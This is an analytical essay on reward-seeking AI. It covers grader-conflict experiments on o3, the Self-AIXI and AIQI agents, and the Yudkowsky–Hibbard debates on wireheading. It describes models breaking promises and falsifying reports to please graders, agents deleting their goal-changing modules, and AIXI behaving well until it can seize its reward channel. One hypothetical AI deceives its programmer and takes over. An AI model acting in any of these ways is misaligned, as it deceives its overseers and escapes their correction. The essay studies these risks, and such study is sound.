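### What the o3 experiments measured

Højmark and colleagues use a narrower definition than Turner's. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer also covers a toy-world learner that stumbled on the button and now presses it in every episode, even if it represents nothing.

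Their method trains copies of a model on invented documents about the grader. The first version failed because the documents described only one party's wishes. The team took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and trained it on documents in which European law favoured one way of writing a list in the programming language Python. The model inferred that the leadership supported European law, and adopted the style. A model that cares only about its users could similarly adopt the grader's preferred style because it assumes that users want the same thing.

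The final version therefore sets two parties against each other and swaps their preferences in a second copy of the model. The team used four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) and three matters of style. They needed 36 copies of each version of o3 to cover six pairs of parties, three matters of style and two directions. They tested four versions from successive stages of the same training run.

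The drift towards the grader appeared in conflicts between the grader and each of the other three parties, but little changed in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on short programming problems and on the task that required breaking a promise, but mixed on a test with ethical dilemmas and another with ordinary programming exercises.

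Almost all of the wide gap in promise-breaking between the two copies of the late version came from the copy that learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The copy that learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke promises about as often as the late version had before any documents. The late version was apparently already behaving as if only finishing counted. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test of honesty, where a model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

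To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour is poor evidence by itself.

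They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one matter of style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15 after such training. This suggests that training a model to hack can also make it seek, even though hacking and seeking are different.

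The LessWrong user vigji (2026) repeated the experiment in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or may have learned too little about graders.

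### Does siding with the grader mean aiming at reward?

The late version of o3 sometimes planned in Bush and colleagues' sense, though it did so in writing. In one transcript, it considered admitting that it couldn't finish the task honestly, predicted that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and decided to make a promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two o3 versions whose reasoning they examined mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts.

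Written reasoning may not drive the behaviour, but there is also some evidence from inside a model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks differently when they are easy to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. Similarly, in the Sokoban experiment, changing the plan changed the moves.

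So some language models do act for the sake of a grader's approval, but this doesn't show that they act for the sake of reward. Nobody was training the copies of o3 during the tests, so approval brought them no reward. A planning reward maximizer that knew this would have had nothing to gain by breaking its promise. The model may have thought it was still in training, or it may have come to want approval whether or not reward follows.

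One could test whether a model aims at reward or at the grader's approval by convincing one copy that the grader's scores will be used in training and another that someone will delete them. A model that aims at reward should side with the grader only in the first case, while one that aims at approval should do so in both. One could also offer the model control of the scores. AIXI would take it if the gain were large enough, but a model that aims to do what the grader approves of might refuse.

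The test can also miss reward-seeking. In some transcripts, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. This looks like loyalty to users, but it would last only as long as the model expected the reward.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore what drives the rise over o3's training run. It suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough.

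Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It breaks down changes in how often a trait appears in a model's behaviour into the training pressures behind them, so that researchers can measure those pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

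A calculation much simpler than either model shows why. Suppose a learner can succeed at each kind of task in two ways, by a habit that works only for that kind or by reasoning about what the grader will reward, which works for all of them. At the start, each habit has a weight of 1 in 100 and grader reasoning has a weight of 1 in a million. Training lasts 20 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task, and each round doubles the weight of any strategy that can succeed in it.

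| Kinds of task | Doublings of each habit | Doublings of grader reasoning | Which is stronger at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Habit, by 10,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | Habit, by about 10 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | Grader reasoning, by about 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | Grader reasoning, by about 26 to 1 |

The result depends on the assumption that grader reasoning carries over perfectly from one kind of task to another while habits don't carry over at all. Trying to do what the user asked also carries over, because it works in most environments, and it probably starts out much more common than grader reasoning. Varied training should strengthen both strategies. Grader reasoning has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted, so the quality of the grading may matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

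The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it directly, because they compare more training with less. A direct test would compare varied training with uniform training of the same total amount.

### Universal agents without the search

The Sokoban network learned a search procedure that its designers hadn't written. Theorists have also done the opposite, removing the search from AIXI.

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed the best-known example, Self-AIXI, in 2023. Where AIXI searches for the best action at every future step, Self-AIXI predicts what it will do, much as it predicts the environment. It has a second mixture, ζ, made up of possible policies, and gives more weight to those that fit its own past behaviour. The value of an action a after a history h is then

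Q(h, a) = Σₓ ξ(x | h, a) · [r + Σ_{a′} ζ(a′ | hax) · Q(hax, a′)]

where r is the reward contained in the input x. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. The only maximum is over the present action, because an average over its own predicted actions has replaced all the later ones.

In the toy world, suppose Self-AIXI has an accurate world model and expects that after one Reach it would Reach again with probability q, and otherwise work for the rest of the episode. It values a first Reach at 40q + 9(1 − q) = 9 + 31q and working throughout at 10, so it reaches only if q is above 1/31, or about 3 per cent. If it doesn't expect to follow through, it leaves the button alone even though it knows what the button does. AIXI, with the same world model, would value the first Reach at 40.

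If Self-AIXI did Reach once, it would find on the next step that a second Reach is worth 40 and Work only 9, so it would Reach again. Its self-model would then improve, and if the episode were repeated, it would be more likely to Reach from the start. But it may never Reach the first time. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a 2025 paper, likewise notes that the agent has to explore enough. It compares Self-AIXI's gradual improvement of its estimates to temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning.

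 Under suitable assumptions, according to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Self-AIXI eventually reaches the same value as AIXI.

Cole Wyeth pointed out in 2025 that some of the assumptions in the original proof were unjustified. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests a repair, in which Self-AIXI takes its best action with probability 1 − τ and otherwise picks one at random. In the toy world, these random picks would eventually produce the first Reach.

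Another difficulty for Self-AIXI is circularity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that Self-AIXI's predictions of itself must come to match its real policy, so it has to include that policy among the ones it considers. But the policy depends on those predictions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses this with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. The paper also suggests that Self-AIXI arguably describes how people plan, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

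*A Model-Free Universal AI* describes an agent called AIQI, which directly predicts the value of each possible action and takes the one with the highest predicted value. It resembles a Q-learner with a universal method of prediction. With enough exploration, its performance eventually comes close to the best possible.

These results concern the long run and don't establish how long an agent needs. But they mean that excellent performance can't prove that an agent searches through plans. The worry that AIXI would seize its reward channel might also apply to an agent that doesn't search, once it had learned what the channel was worth. The two agents would differ at the beginning, when AIXI could go for a button that nobody had ever pressed.

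### Four kinds of system

Systems fall into four kinds, depending on whether they plan and, if so, what they plan for. In the third column, each system in the toy world receives convincing information that the button works before it has ever tried it.

| Kind | What determines its choices | Response to the news about the button | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | Learned responses | None, unless training has linked such news to an action | The simple policy-gradient learner |
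| Planning toward a learned target | Predictions about an outcome that training led it to pursue | Takes the button only if that serves the target | The Sokoban network |
| Planning toward reward | Predictions of reward | Takes the button if the expected gain is large enough | AIXI |
| Planning toward a fixed utility function | Predictions scored by a function that it already has | Takes the button only if that raises its utility | A planner designed to count real boxes |

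A planner with a learned target can make the same choices as one with a fixed utility function. Designers can read a utility function they wrote, but they have to infer a learned target from experiments like those on the Sokoban network, and more training may change that target.

Self-AIXI and AIQI fit the table badly because they choose actions by predicted reward with little or no search. The late version of o3 is also hard to place. If approval counts as reward, it belongs with the planners toward reward; otherwise, approval is its learned target. Its row may also depend on the input. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and a model could rely on simple habits that please users in ordinary conversation, then start reasoning about graders when given a programming task that resembles its training.

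## Yudkowsky and Hibbard on reinforcement, 2001 to 2008

When Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about reinforcement, they had no agreed names for planning reward maximizers and policy-gradient learners, and each wrote about more than one kind of system. The best clue to which kind either had in mind is what the machine compares when it chooses.

### Learning from failure without reward

The AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 book is a planner. It has one ultimate goal, Friendliness, and wants other things only because it believes they serve that goal. For example, it improves its own code because it expects a better AI to help people more. If it stopped believing that, it would stop wanting to improve. It is close to a fixed-utility planner, although it treats its ultimate goal as a guess that its programmers can correct.

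Such a planner doesn't need reward, but it still has to give up on actions that don't work. Yudkowsky explained how with the example of a thunderstorm. An AI that wants a loud noise has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor. One night, it observes that a loud noise often follows a flash of light within thirty seconds, and that brighter flashes bring louder noises sooner. The AI knows that it can brighten the room a little with the monitor, so it considers using the monitor to make thunder.

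The AI assigns a probability of 80 per cent to the hypothesis that flashes cause noise. If the hypothesis is true, a flash should produce a noise 95 per cent of the time. A noise is worth 100 and flashing the monitor is worth −1, so the expected gain from flashing is 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75. Waiting is worth about 1, because there is a 1 per cent chance of real lightning. The AI therefore flashes the monitor, but no noise follows.

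We can picture 100 possible worlds. The hypothesis is true in 80 of them, and in 76 of those a noise follows the flash. It is false in the other 20, where no noise follows. Silence rules out the 76, leaving 24 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 4 of them. The AI's confidence falls to 4/24, or about 17 per cent. If no noise follows a second flash, it falls to about 1 per cent.

| Failed attempts | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Advantage of flashing over waiting |
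|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | 17% | 14.99 |
| 2 | 1% | −0.06 |

After one failure another attempt is still worthwhile, but after two the AI stops.

Yudkowsky called this Bayesian reinforcement. Like an animal after a punishment, the AI does less of what failed. But it still wants a noise as much as before, and only its beliefs about how to get one have changed. Someone could have corrected those beliefs without the failed attempt by explaining that lightning causes both the flash and the thunder, an explanation that a simple policy-gradient learner couldn't have used.

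A planner can also persist through failure if it expects to fail often. Some people worried that an AI without curiosity as an independent drive would stop exploring after a few disappointments. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers could tell it, with 98 per cent confidence, that curiosity succeeds once in a thousand tries but brings an enormous benefit when it does. It would then take 1,694 failures in a row to lower the AI's confidence in that claim to 90 per cent, and 6,086 to lower it to 10 per cent.

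Yudkowsky contrasted this planner with an associative system, in which desirability spreads to anything that resembles or accompanies something desirable. After the storm, such a system would become "fond" of flashes and keep flashing the monitor even though no noise came. Yudkowsky claimed that a causal planner could do anything useful that an associative system could, and would never be more than 1 per cent slower. He offered this as a challenge to critics, without proof.

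The contrast leaves out the policy-gradient learner, which neither plans nor grows fond of things it sees near a reward.

The book's treatment of wireheading has the same gap. A planner that foresees its goal system breaking down and flooding it with pleasure would judge that future by its present goals and react, in Yudkowsky's words, with "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!" He also discussed Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote about in 1983, which invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule rose almost to the top of the ratings by adding its own name to the discoverers of each valuable new conjecture. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the code from changes by the rest of the program.

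Yudkowsky thought that a moderately mature AI would recognize such tricks as bad because it could predict that they would defeat its goals, and that until it could make such predictions, it should leave its goal system alone. That seems right for a planner with goals of its own. But Eurisko hadn't predicted anything, and the rule rose only because it happened to score well. A policy-gradient learner might find the button by chance in much the same way, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't protect against that.

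### The machine that freezes its own goals

Members of SL4 discussed Hibbard's book in October 2002. Goertzel wrote that its thesis was that nobody can program intelligent behaviour, and that machines must learn it by reinforcement, as brains do. When another member called this nonsense, Hibbard replied that he had never said machines learn intelligence itself.

In December Yudkowsky objected that a simple goal system running on reinforcement would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. Hibbard suspected that he had in mind a machine without a world model. So on 12 December Yudkowsky restated the argument for a machine that can imagine new behaviour and predict its results. He called this a "flat" reinforcement system, because its goals lack some of the structure that human goals have. The argument has four premises:

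1. The system contains modules that change its goals in response to outside events, such as a smile or a frown.
2. It judges possible futures by the goals it has now.
3. It can predict what its later self will do, and it can change its own code.
4. If the modules change its goals, its later self will bring about futures that its present goals rate lower.

The system therefore deletes the modules. In Yudkowsky's phrase, it "flash-freezes itself" as soon as it can modify itself, and keeps whatever goals it has at that moment.

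Suppose training has given a robot the goal of finishing boxes, and it can finish one on each step of work. It has ten steps left. It predicts that after four of them its trainers will start rewarding rest, which will change its goal to resting. If it leaves alone the modules that let rewards change its goal, it expects to finish 4 boxes. If it spends the first step deleting them, it expects to finish 9, so it deletes them.

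AIXI would do the opposite. In the same situation, it could earn a reward of 1 on each of four steps of work and six steps of rest, for a total of 10. Without its reward channel it would get nothing, so it would protect the channel and might try to seize it.

The machine in this argument is a planner with learned goals. Reward shaped those goals but isn't one of them, and the machine treats further reward as a threat to them. Turner used almost the same reasoning in 2022 to argue that a trained agent might avoid wireheading.

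The argument seems sound for a machine that fits the premises, but the modules might do more than change goals. In a neural network, the updates that change the network's goals also improve its skills. If the robot lost skill without the modules and half its boxes came out wrong, deleting the modules would yield 4.5 good boxes instead of 9, barely more than the 4 it would get by leaving them alone. If it lost slightly more skill than that, it would keep them.

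Hibbard made a related point on 13 December. He wrote that reinforcement learning is fundamental to how brains work, not an optional module, and that a brain will need to keep learning as long as it can't predict the universe perfectly.

Hibbard's main reply was that planning emerges from reinforcement learning and does not need to be designed separately. He held that robust credit assignment requires a simulation of the world, which the learner can also use to reason about goals.

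Hibbard supported this with an outline of how brains evolved. Nerve cells first connected sensors to actions. Then animals learned which responses to make, and acquired simple values, such as that eating is good. Brains next developed simulation to help with credit assignment, and this later grew into planning. He also wrote that a beginner at chess may consider as many alternatives as a master, but the master's plans consist of larger units, learned from the results of many earlier plans.

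The claim that credit assignment requires a world model is too strong, because REINFORCE assigns credit without one by relying on many repetitions. But Hibbard was talking about robust learning in a complicated world, where that many repetitions may be impractical. The Sokoban network supports him to some extent, since training by reward alone gave it the ability to plan, although its plans were about boxes rather than reward.

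Yudkowsky doubted that planning emerges from reinforcement, but admitted that he hadn't tried to work it out. He also thought the question made no difference, because he had already given his machine a world model. He denied that human morality would emerge from reinforcement. In his view, people became capable of altruism because their ancestors argued about one another's motives, which put particular evolutionary pressures on their goals. An AI would have no such ancestors, so its designers would have to transfer moral complexity to it directly.

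Hibbard replied that a machine with a world model would predict how changing itself would affect its values and would refuse any change that harmed them, which would lock it into serving human happiness. He compared it to a mother who wouldn't modify her brain to stop loving her children. He conceded that nobody could prove its values would never drift, and said that Goertzel had raised that objection, the opposite of Yudkowsky's.

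Both men expected the machine to protect what it valued, but they disagreed about whether reinforcement would change its values. In Yudkowsky's machine, reinforcement rewrites the goals, while in Hibbard's a fixed value determines what counts as reinforcement, and learning changes the machine's behaviour and its picture of the world. Hibbard's machine has no reason to delete its learning, because learning helps it make people happy, so the argument about freezing doesn't apply to it. But the design depends heavily on the designers getting the value right at the start. When Yudkowsky asked how it would recover from philosophical errors by its programmers, Hibbard called this a major issue for any design.

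### Mannequins and a mother's love

When the two returned to the subject in May 2003, Yudkowsky cited his thunderstorm example as evidence that reinforcement emerges from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard answered that the example describes a Bayesian way of doing reinforcement learning but doesn't show that reinforcement learning comes from reasoning. He was right about the example, because the AI in the storm can already reason and already wants a noise, so the example can't show how its reasoning or its wanting arose.

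The sharper exchange came at the end of the month, when Yudkowsky objected that tiny mannequins would pass the test for happiness in Hibbard's draft law. Hibbard quoted him as adding that the design would appear to work until the machine could physically replace people, or for as long as it calculated that it couldn't win a fight against them.

Only a planner could wait for its chance in this way. But the mannequin example doesn't fit a planner like AIXI well, because AIXI could get the same reward more easily by sending the highest possible score straight to its own input. The example fits a planner that predicts future scenes and scores them with the happiness recognizer. A false signal would be worthless to that planner, because its goal is the scenes themselves, but it would score a smiling mannequin as highly as a smiling person.

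Hibbard answered that no intelligent machine would be so crude. He argued that babies at first love their mothers because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and that as they learn about the world, these simple values connect to a much richer set of values about their mothers. An intelligent machine would likewise come to associate happiness with family life, good health, freedom and friends. Hibbard added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but never considered giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

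This answer could describe two different machines. Suppose a machine gets 1 unit of reward a day from hearing the happy voice of the person it lives with, and could get 5 from a recording. If it cares about the person only as a means to the sound, it should switch to the recording, but if it has come to care about the person's happiness for its own sake, it should refuse, even though it knows the recording would bring more reward.

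Hibbard's example of his wife fits the machine that refuses. The sound may have helped him learn to love her, but he now cares about her rather than the sound. Similarly, a grown child can still love a mother long after giving up milk.

Yet two weeks earlier, on 16 May, Hibbard had written that this elaboration of values "is the same as the creation of subgoals" in the institute's analysis. In that analysis, a subgoal matters only as a means to another goal. A baby whose love was only a subgoal of getting milk and warmth would lose interest in its mother once a bottle and a blanket provided them better. On 26 May Hibbard also predicted that an AI "will try to satisfy its reinforcement values". Both remarks suggest a machine that would switch to the recording.

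The machine with acquired values gives Hibbard a better answer to the mannequin objection, but it weakens his law, which fixed only the initial value. If training can replace that value with others, safety depends on which values the machine learns. The game-playing program had a good reward for collecting coins, but it learned to run to the right instead.

A third possibility is that the machine plans for human happiness, as its world model represents it, rather than for the recognizer's output. Mannequins would then have no value to it, because they aren't happy. This seems closest to what Hibbard hoped for, but an accurate world model isn't enough to produce it. The model would include both the fact that mannequins aren't happy and the fact that the recognizer responds to them, and the machine would still have to value happiness rather than the recognizer's response. Hibbard had written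 on 26 May that values and intelligence are independent. He was arguing that a simple value could drive unlimited intelligence, but the same independence means that more intelligence needn't correct a value.

Hibbard answered the objection about drugs separately, arguing that they bring happiness in the short term but not the long term. Suppose a drug adds 5 points of happiness a day for ten days and then subtracts 1 a day. Over 100 days it scores 50 − 90 = −40, while ordinary happiness at 1 a day scores 100. Even a planner that cared only about the recognizer's output would reject this drug if it looked far enough ahead. But it would accept a drug that never wore off, or mannequins with permanent smiles if the recognizer counted them as happy.

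Hibbard's stronger reply was that Yudkowsky's argument counts against any value that a designer defines by what a machine observes. Any test for happiness will accept some things that its designers would reject. The institute avoided this problem only by leaving its ultimate goal vague, and Hibbard feared that powerful organizations would interpret the vague words to suit themselves. Values such as universal altruism also exist at first only as words, and a machine can't understand words until it has learned a lot. Hibbard thought it needed a simpler value to guide that learning.

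Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this on 10 May, when he called his 2001 theory incomplete and said a finished one would have to refer only to physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations it could perform. So neither man had a value that was both precise enough to build and safe.

### Smiley faces and tanks

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Nick Bostrom was editing. In the chapter, he quoted the passage from Hibbard's 2001 column about building a happiness recognizer into a more powerful machine, and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with microscopic pictures of smiley faces.

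The draft also included a story in which the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks happened to be taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story may be a legend, but the argument depends only on such a mistake being possible.

On 5 June Hibbard complained that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could build a recognizer more accurate than a person, and that pictures of smiley faces wouldn't fool it.

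Yudkowsky replied the next day that a neural network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks. People call the mistake stupid because they know what the programmers wanted, he argued, but the network had only its examples. An AI doesn't inspect its own code and return it to the programmers if the code does the wrong thing, he wrote: "The AI *is* the code." He also argued that until the machine is powerful enough to fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, nobody has a chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it is, its teachers' frowns are too few to outweigh them.

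Yudkowsky explained the point more exactly on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, since even an ordinary neural network can do that. The harder question is whether it will put them in different classes. A computer can detect a difference of a single dot between two photographs by comparing them. But nothing in a photograph labels it as a good or bad example of happiness, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

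In his illustration, an AI first learns from fifteen pictures. Three show smiles, which count as good examples, and the other twelve show dogs, cats, boats and a car. The AI then becomes superintelligent and meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, galaxies and tiny factories. The rules "human smiles count" and "anything shaped like a smile counts" classify the smiley faces differently, but both fit the original fifteen pictures perfectly, so more computing power can't reveal a mistake in either rule.

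There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort the new things into two classes, and for each of them some rule fits the old pictures perfectly. A learner therefore needs a bias toward some rules over others before it encounters the new cases. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, but that might not help here, since a program that detects two dots above a curve could well be shorter than one that detects human happiness.

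Hibbard's best reply was that people solve this problem all the time. They learn words from a limited number of examples, yet they usually agree about new cases, and almost everyone agrees that a tiny smiley face isn't a human being. On 15 June he argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it was reinforced for agreeing with them. If it asked about the first smiley face, its teachers could say no, and that would eliminate the wrong rule.

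This works if the machine asks before it acts and wants its teachers' honest answer. Yudkowsky had already replied that the machine would have the same problem recognizing agreement, since it might count a vast number of microscopic loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Richard Loosemore's essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, which returns to the debate after Yudkowsky's chapter came out in 2008, calls this reaction the majority lay opinion.

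Both assumptions can be true of a planner. It can know that people would reject the smiley faces and still score the future with a recognizer that accepts them, just as a fixed-utility planner can know exactly how much reward it is giving up. Hibbard's 2001 design made this mismatch quite likely, because the machine that learned what happiness looks like would be simpler than the one that controlled the galaxy.

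### Reinforcement learning as a problem

On 7 June Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning had to fail at intelligence, or could produce an intelligent machine that had to be unfriendly. Yudkowsky answered that he believed the first but was currently discussing the second. He didn't expect to settle the matter by naming something that reinforcement learning lacked, because he thought Hibbard would say that reinforcement learning had always included it.

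Hibbard said that reinforcement learning is a formal statement of a problem, which many algorithms can solve, including some that nobody has discovered. He counted evolution as an example, because survival and reproduction reinforce mutations, and science as another, because successful predictions reinforce theories. The failure of a particular neural network therefore couldn't refute him. He also took human brains to be reinforcement learners, and thought they showed that the approach was good enough for intelligence.

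That is a fair defence against the story of the tanks. But a category this wide includes AIXI, the policy-gradient learner and the self-freezing planner, which treat reward in three different ways. The result can also depart far from the reward. Evolution reinforced whatever led to more surviving offspring, and it produced people who plan ahead and use contraception. Calling a machine a reinforcement learner in this sense therefore doesn't establish whether it will be safe or fatal.

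Hibbard was more specific about safety. In his message of 7 June, he challenged Yudkowsky to criticize a stronger version of his own proposal. The machine would average people's happiness, give extra weight to unhappiness, and count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would have no motive to kill unhappy people.

Suppose three people have happiness scores of 8, 7 and 0, with an average of 5. If the dead don't count, killing the third person raises the average to 7.5. If a dead person counts as −10, the killing lowers the average to about 1.7. Only a machine that compares possible futures could have the motive to kill that Hibbard wanted to remove, so by this point he clearly had a planner in mind. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, and declined to discuss them at length.

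### A recognizer that keeps learning

Hibbard's third complaint about the draft chapter was that it attacked an idea he had abandoned. In a 2004 conference paper, which he quoted in his first message, he had replaced the built-in recognizer with two layers of learning. The first layer learns to recognize people and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognizes. The second learns how to act, and is reinforced by happiness as the first layer recognizes it. Hibbard thought this was safer because people and the world would change. By 2006 he had said that he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 column.

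Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. That seems too harsh, because teachers can correct a recognizer that keeps learning, whereas a fixed one retains its early mistakes. But the new design also lets a planner influence its own standard by changing the people who teach it.

Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4, raised the case of a machine that finds people's pleasure centres and leaves them switched on. Hibbard answered on 8 June that most people wouldn't recognize the result as long-term life satisfaction, which they associate with love, meaningful work and good conversation. He said the machine would use the same judgement and keep relearning it as people changed. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, while Hibbard's machine would act only on what makes them happy. Hibbard thought that what people say is an important part of how they express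 their happiness.

However, people with their pleasure centres switched on might say that they were delighted. Suppose the machine's present recognizer gives ordinary life a score of 6 and permanent stimulation a 2. After relearning from the stimulated people, it would give stimulation a 10. A planner that scores the future with the recognizer it will have after relearning would therefore favour switching on everyone's pleasure centres.

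A planner that scores futures with its present recognizer should leave people alone. But it also has a reason to stop relearning, because a different recognizer might lead its later self to choose futures that the present one scores lower. This is the self-freezing machine of December 2002. A simple policy-gradient learner wouldn't face this choice, but it could still find by chance a way of changing its teachers.

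The planner could avoid this problem if it treated its present recognizer as an uncertain estimate of what people's happiness is. It would then use corrections from ordinary people to improve the estimate, and could discount answers from people whose brains it had altered. Yudkowsky's 2001 book had proposed something similar for the goals of a Friendly AI. But in his message of 12 June 2006, he wrote that he couldn't think of any positive proposal in that book that he still considered correct, except perhaps a piece of standard Bayesian mathematics.

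## AIXI as the model of a learning machine, 2003 to 2012

In February 2003, between his two exchanges with Hibbard, Yudkowsky argued about AI morality with Goertzel on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goertzel was building a system called Novamente, and Yudkowsky wanted to persuade him that he wasn't ready to build anything smarter than a human. As a test, he asked Goertzel to work out what would happen if somebody used Goertzel's methods to teach AIXI instead of Novamente. If AIXI would wipe out humanity and Goertzel failed to notice, Yudkowsky wanted him to accept that as a "practice loss".

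AIXI suited the purpose because its definition is complete. Hutter had dated his long report on it 17 January 2003, only a few weeks earlier. Yudkowsky complained that people can always explain away a flaw in an informal theory. He gave the example of trying to explain to Hibbard why reinforcement alone wouldn't produce Friendliness, to which Hibbard had replied in December that he was forgetting about credit assignment. Yudkowsky called AIXI "an acid test of your intuitions" because nobody can defend it by promising to add a feature later.

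### From AIXI to the programmer

Yudkowsky's inference runs roughly as follows:

1. AIXI's equation is complete, so a person can work out how it would respond to a given way of teaching it.
2. If Goertzel taught AIXI by experience, it would seem to learn good behaviour and would then destroy humanity once it was able to.
3. Anyone who knows how to build a safe AI knows what makes it safe, and could see that AIXI lacks it.
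4. Goertzel did not see this.

Goertzel therefore doesn't know how to make Novamente safe. This argument is about what the programmer understands and doesn't assume that Novamente works like AIXI, so pointing out that the two systems differ doesn't answer it.

The second premise follows from the way AIXI plans, given the assumptions its critics usually make about control of the reward channel. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 on each step for behaving as its teachers wish. If it tries to seize the reward channel, they catch it with probability c and it gets nothing from then on; otherwise it gets 5 on every step. With n steps left, good behaviour is worth n and the attempt is worth 5n(1 − c), so AIXI behaves well whenever c is above 0.8. It behaves perfectly whether its teachers have a 99 per cent or an 81 per cent chance of catching it, so they would see no gradual decline that might warn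 them. If AIXI expects its chances to keep improving, it will wait even longer before trying.

Yudkowsky called this kind of outcome a silent catastrophic failure, and illustrated it with a different machine. A programmer believes that all morality is rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow at most linearly. He builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperating serves its interests, and punishes it whenever it stops. The AI depends on him for most of its information, so it cooperates, as his theory predicts. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to realize that he is wrong about its growth, and that it would gain more by turning people into computing material than by trading with them. It also knows what deception is, because he had to explain deception to explain cooperation. It offers him a new antibiotic in exchange for permission to experiment with protein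 synthesis, and a year later it has turned the whole solar system into computing material.

Goertzel planned to learn about AI morality by experimenting with AI systems. He told Yudkowsky that he wasn't sure an informal theory would be good enough, and that he might decide as the work progressed that he needed a systematic one. Yudkowsky answered that Goertzel was then relying on experiments to find out whether he needed a theory. If the failures give no visible sign, he won't find out that way. This is a better argument than the test itself because it doesn't depend on what Goertzel happened to notice about AIXI.

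Goertzel agreed that AI morality was a deep problem. But he said Yudkowsky's publications didn't show that it had no significant chance of going right by accident, or give any basis for even a rough estimate of the probability of disaster. Yudkowsky conceded this. His conclusion came from a theory he hadn't written down. It held that a moral AI must contain some "critical string" of information too long to arise by chance, so programmers would have to copy it from existing people or recreate the conditions of human evolution with impossible precision.

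Goertzel said that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI. He was typing at about 90 words a minute and had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about funding. He wrote that his team understood Novamente far better, so one could infer little about what they would spot in it from what he had spotted in AIXI in a few spare moments.

That seems a fair answer to the fourth premise. Failing to see the danger in AIXI reveals a gap in someone's understanding if he has studied it for a week, but not if he has barely looked at it. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI is so simple that anyone who could build a system with a given kind of behaviour should see at once whether AIXI has it. He added that being tired doesn't protect researchers from the consequences of their mistakes. This is a good reason for Goertzel to find the time to study AIXI, but the fact that he hasn't had time is still not evidence about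 Novamente.

### A puzzle that AIXI could not solve

Yudkowsky knew that he was asking Goertzel to trust a theory that Goertzel couldn't read. He suggested that Goertzel treat him like an expert in a distant field and check the claims that could be checked. One of these was that people can easily earn the maximum reward on some problems that AIXI can't solve even in principle. He said he had seen this as soon as he read AIXI's definition, because AIXI can't handle "Golden correlations", a term he had explained to only two other people.

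Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, guessed that the puzzle involved statements like those in Gödel's theorem, which are true but unprovable in a formal system if that system is consistent. Yudkowsky said it did not, and expected AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, to be better than people at spotting such statements. His example resembled the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He argued that AIXI does badly in such situations because it cannot reason about itself.

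Yudkowsky had specified that the puzzle should measure success strictly by reward and have nothing to do with Friendliness. So a correct solution would show that he understood AIXI and that AIXI has a weakness, but not that AIXI is dangerous. A machine that can't reason about itself might even be easier to control.

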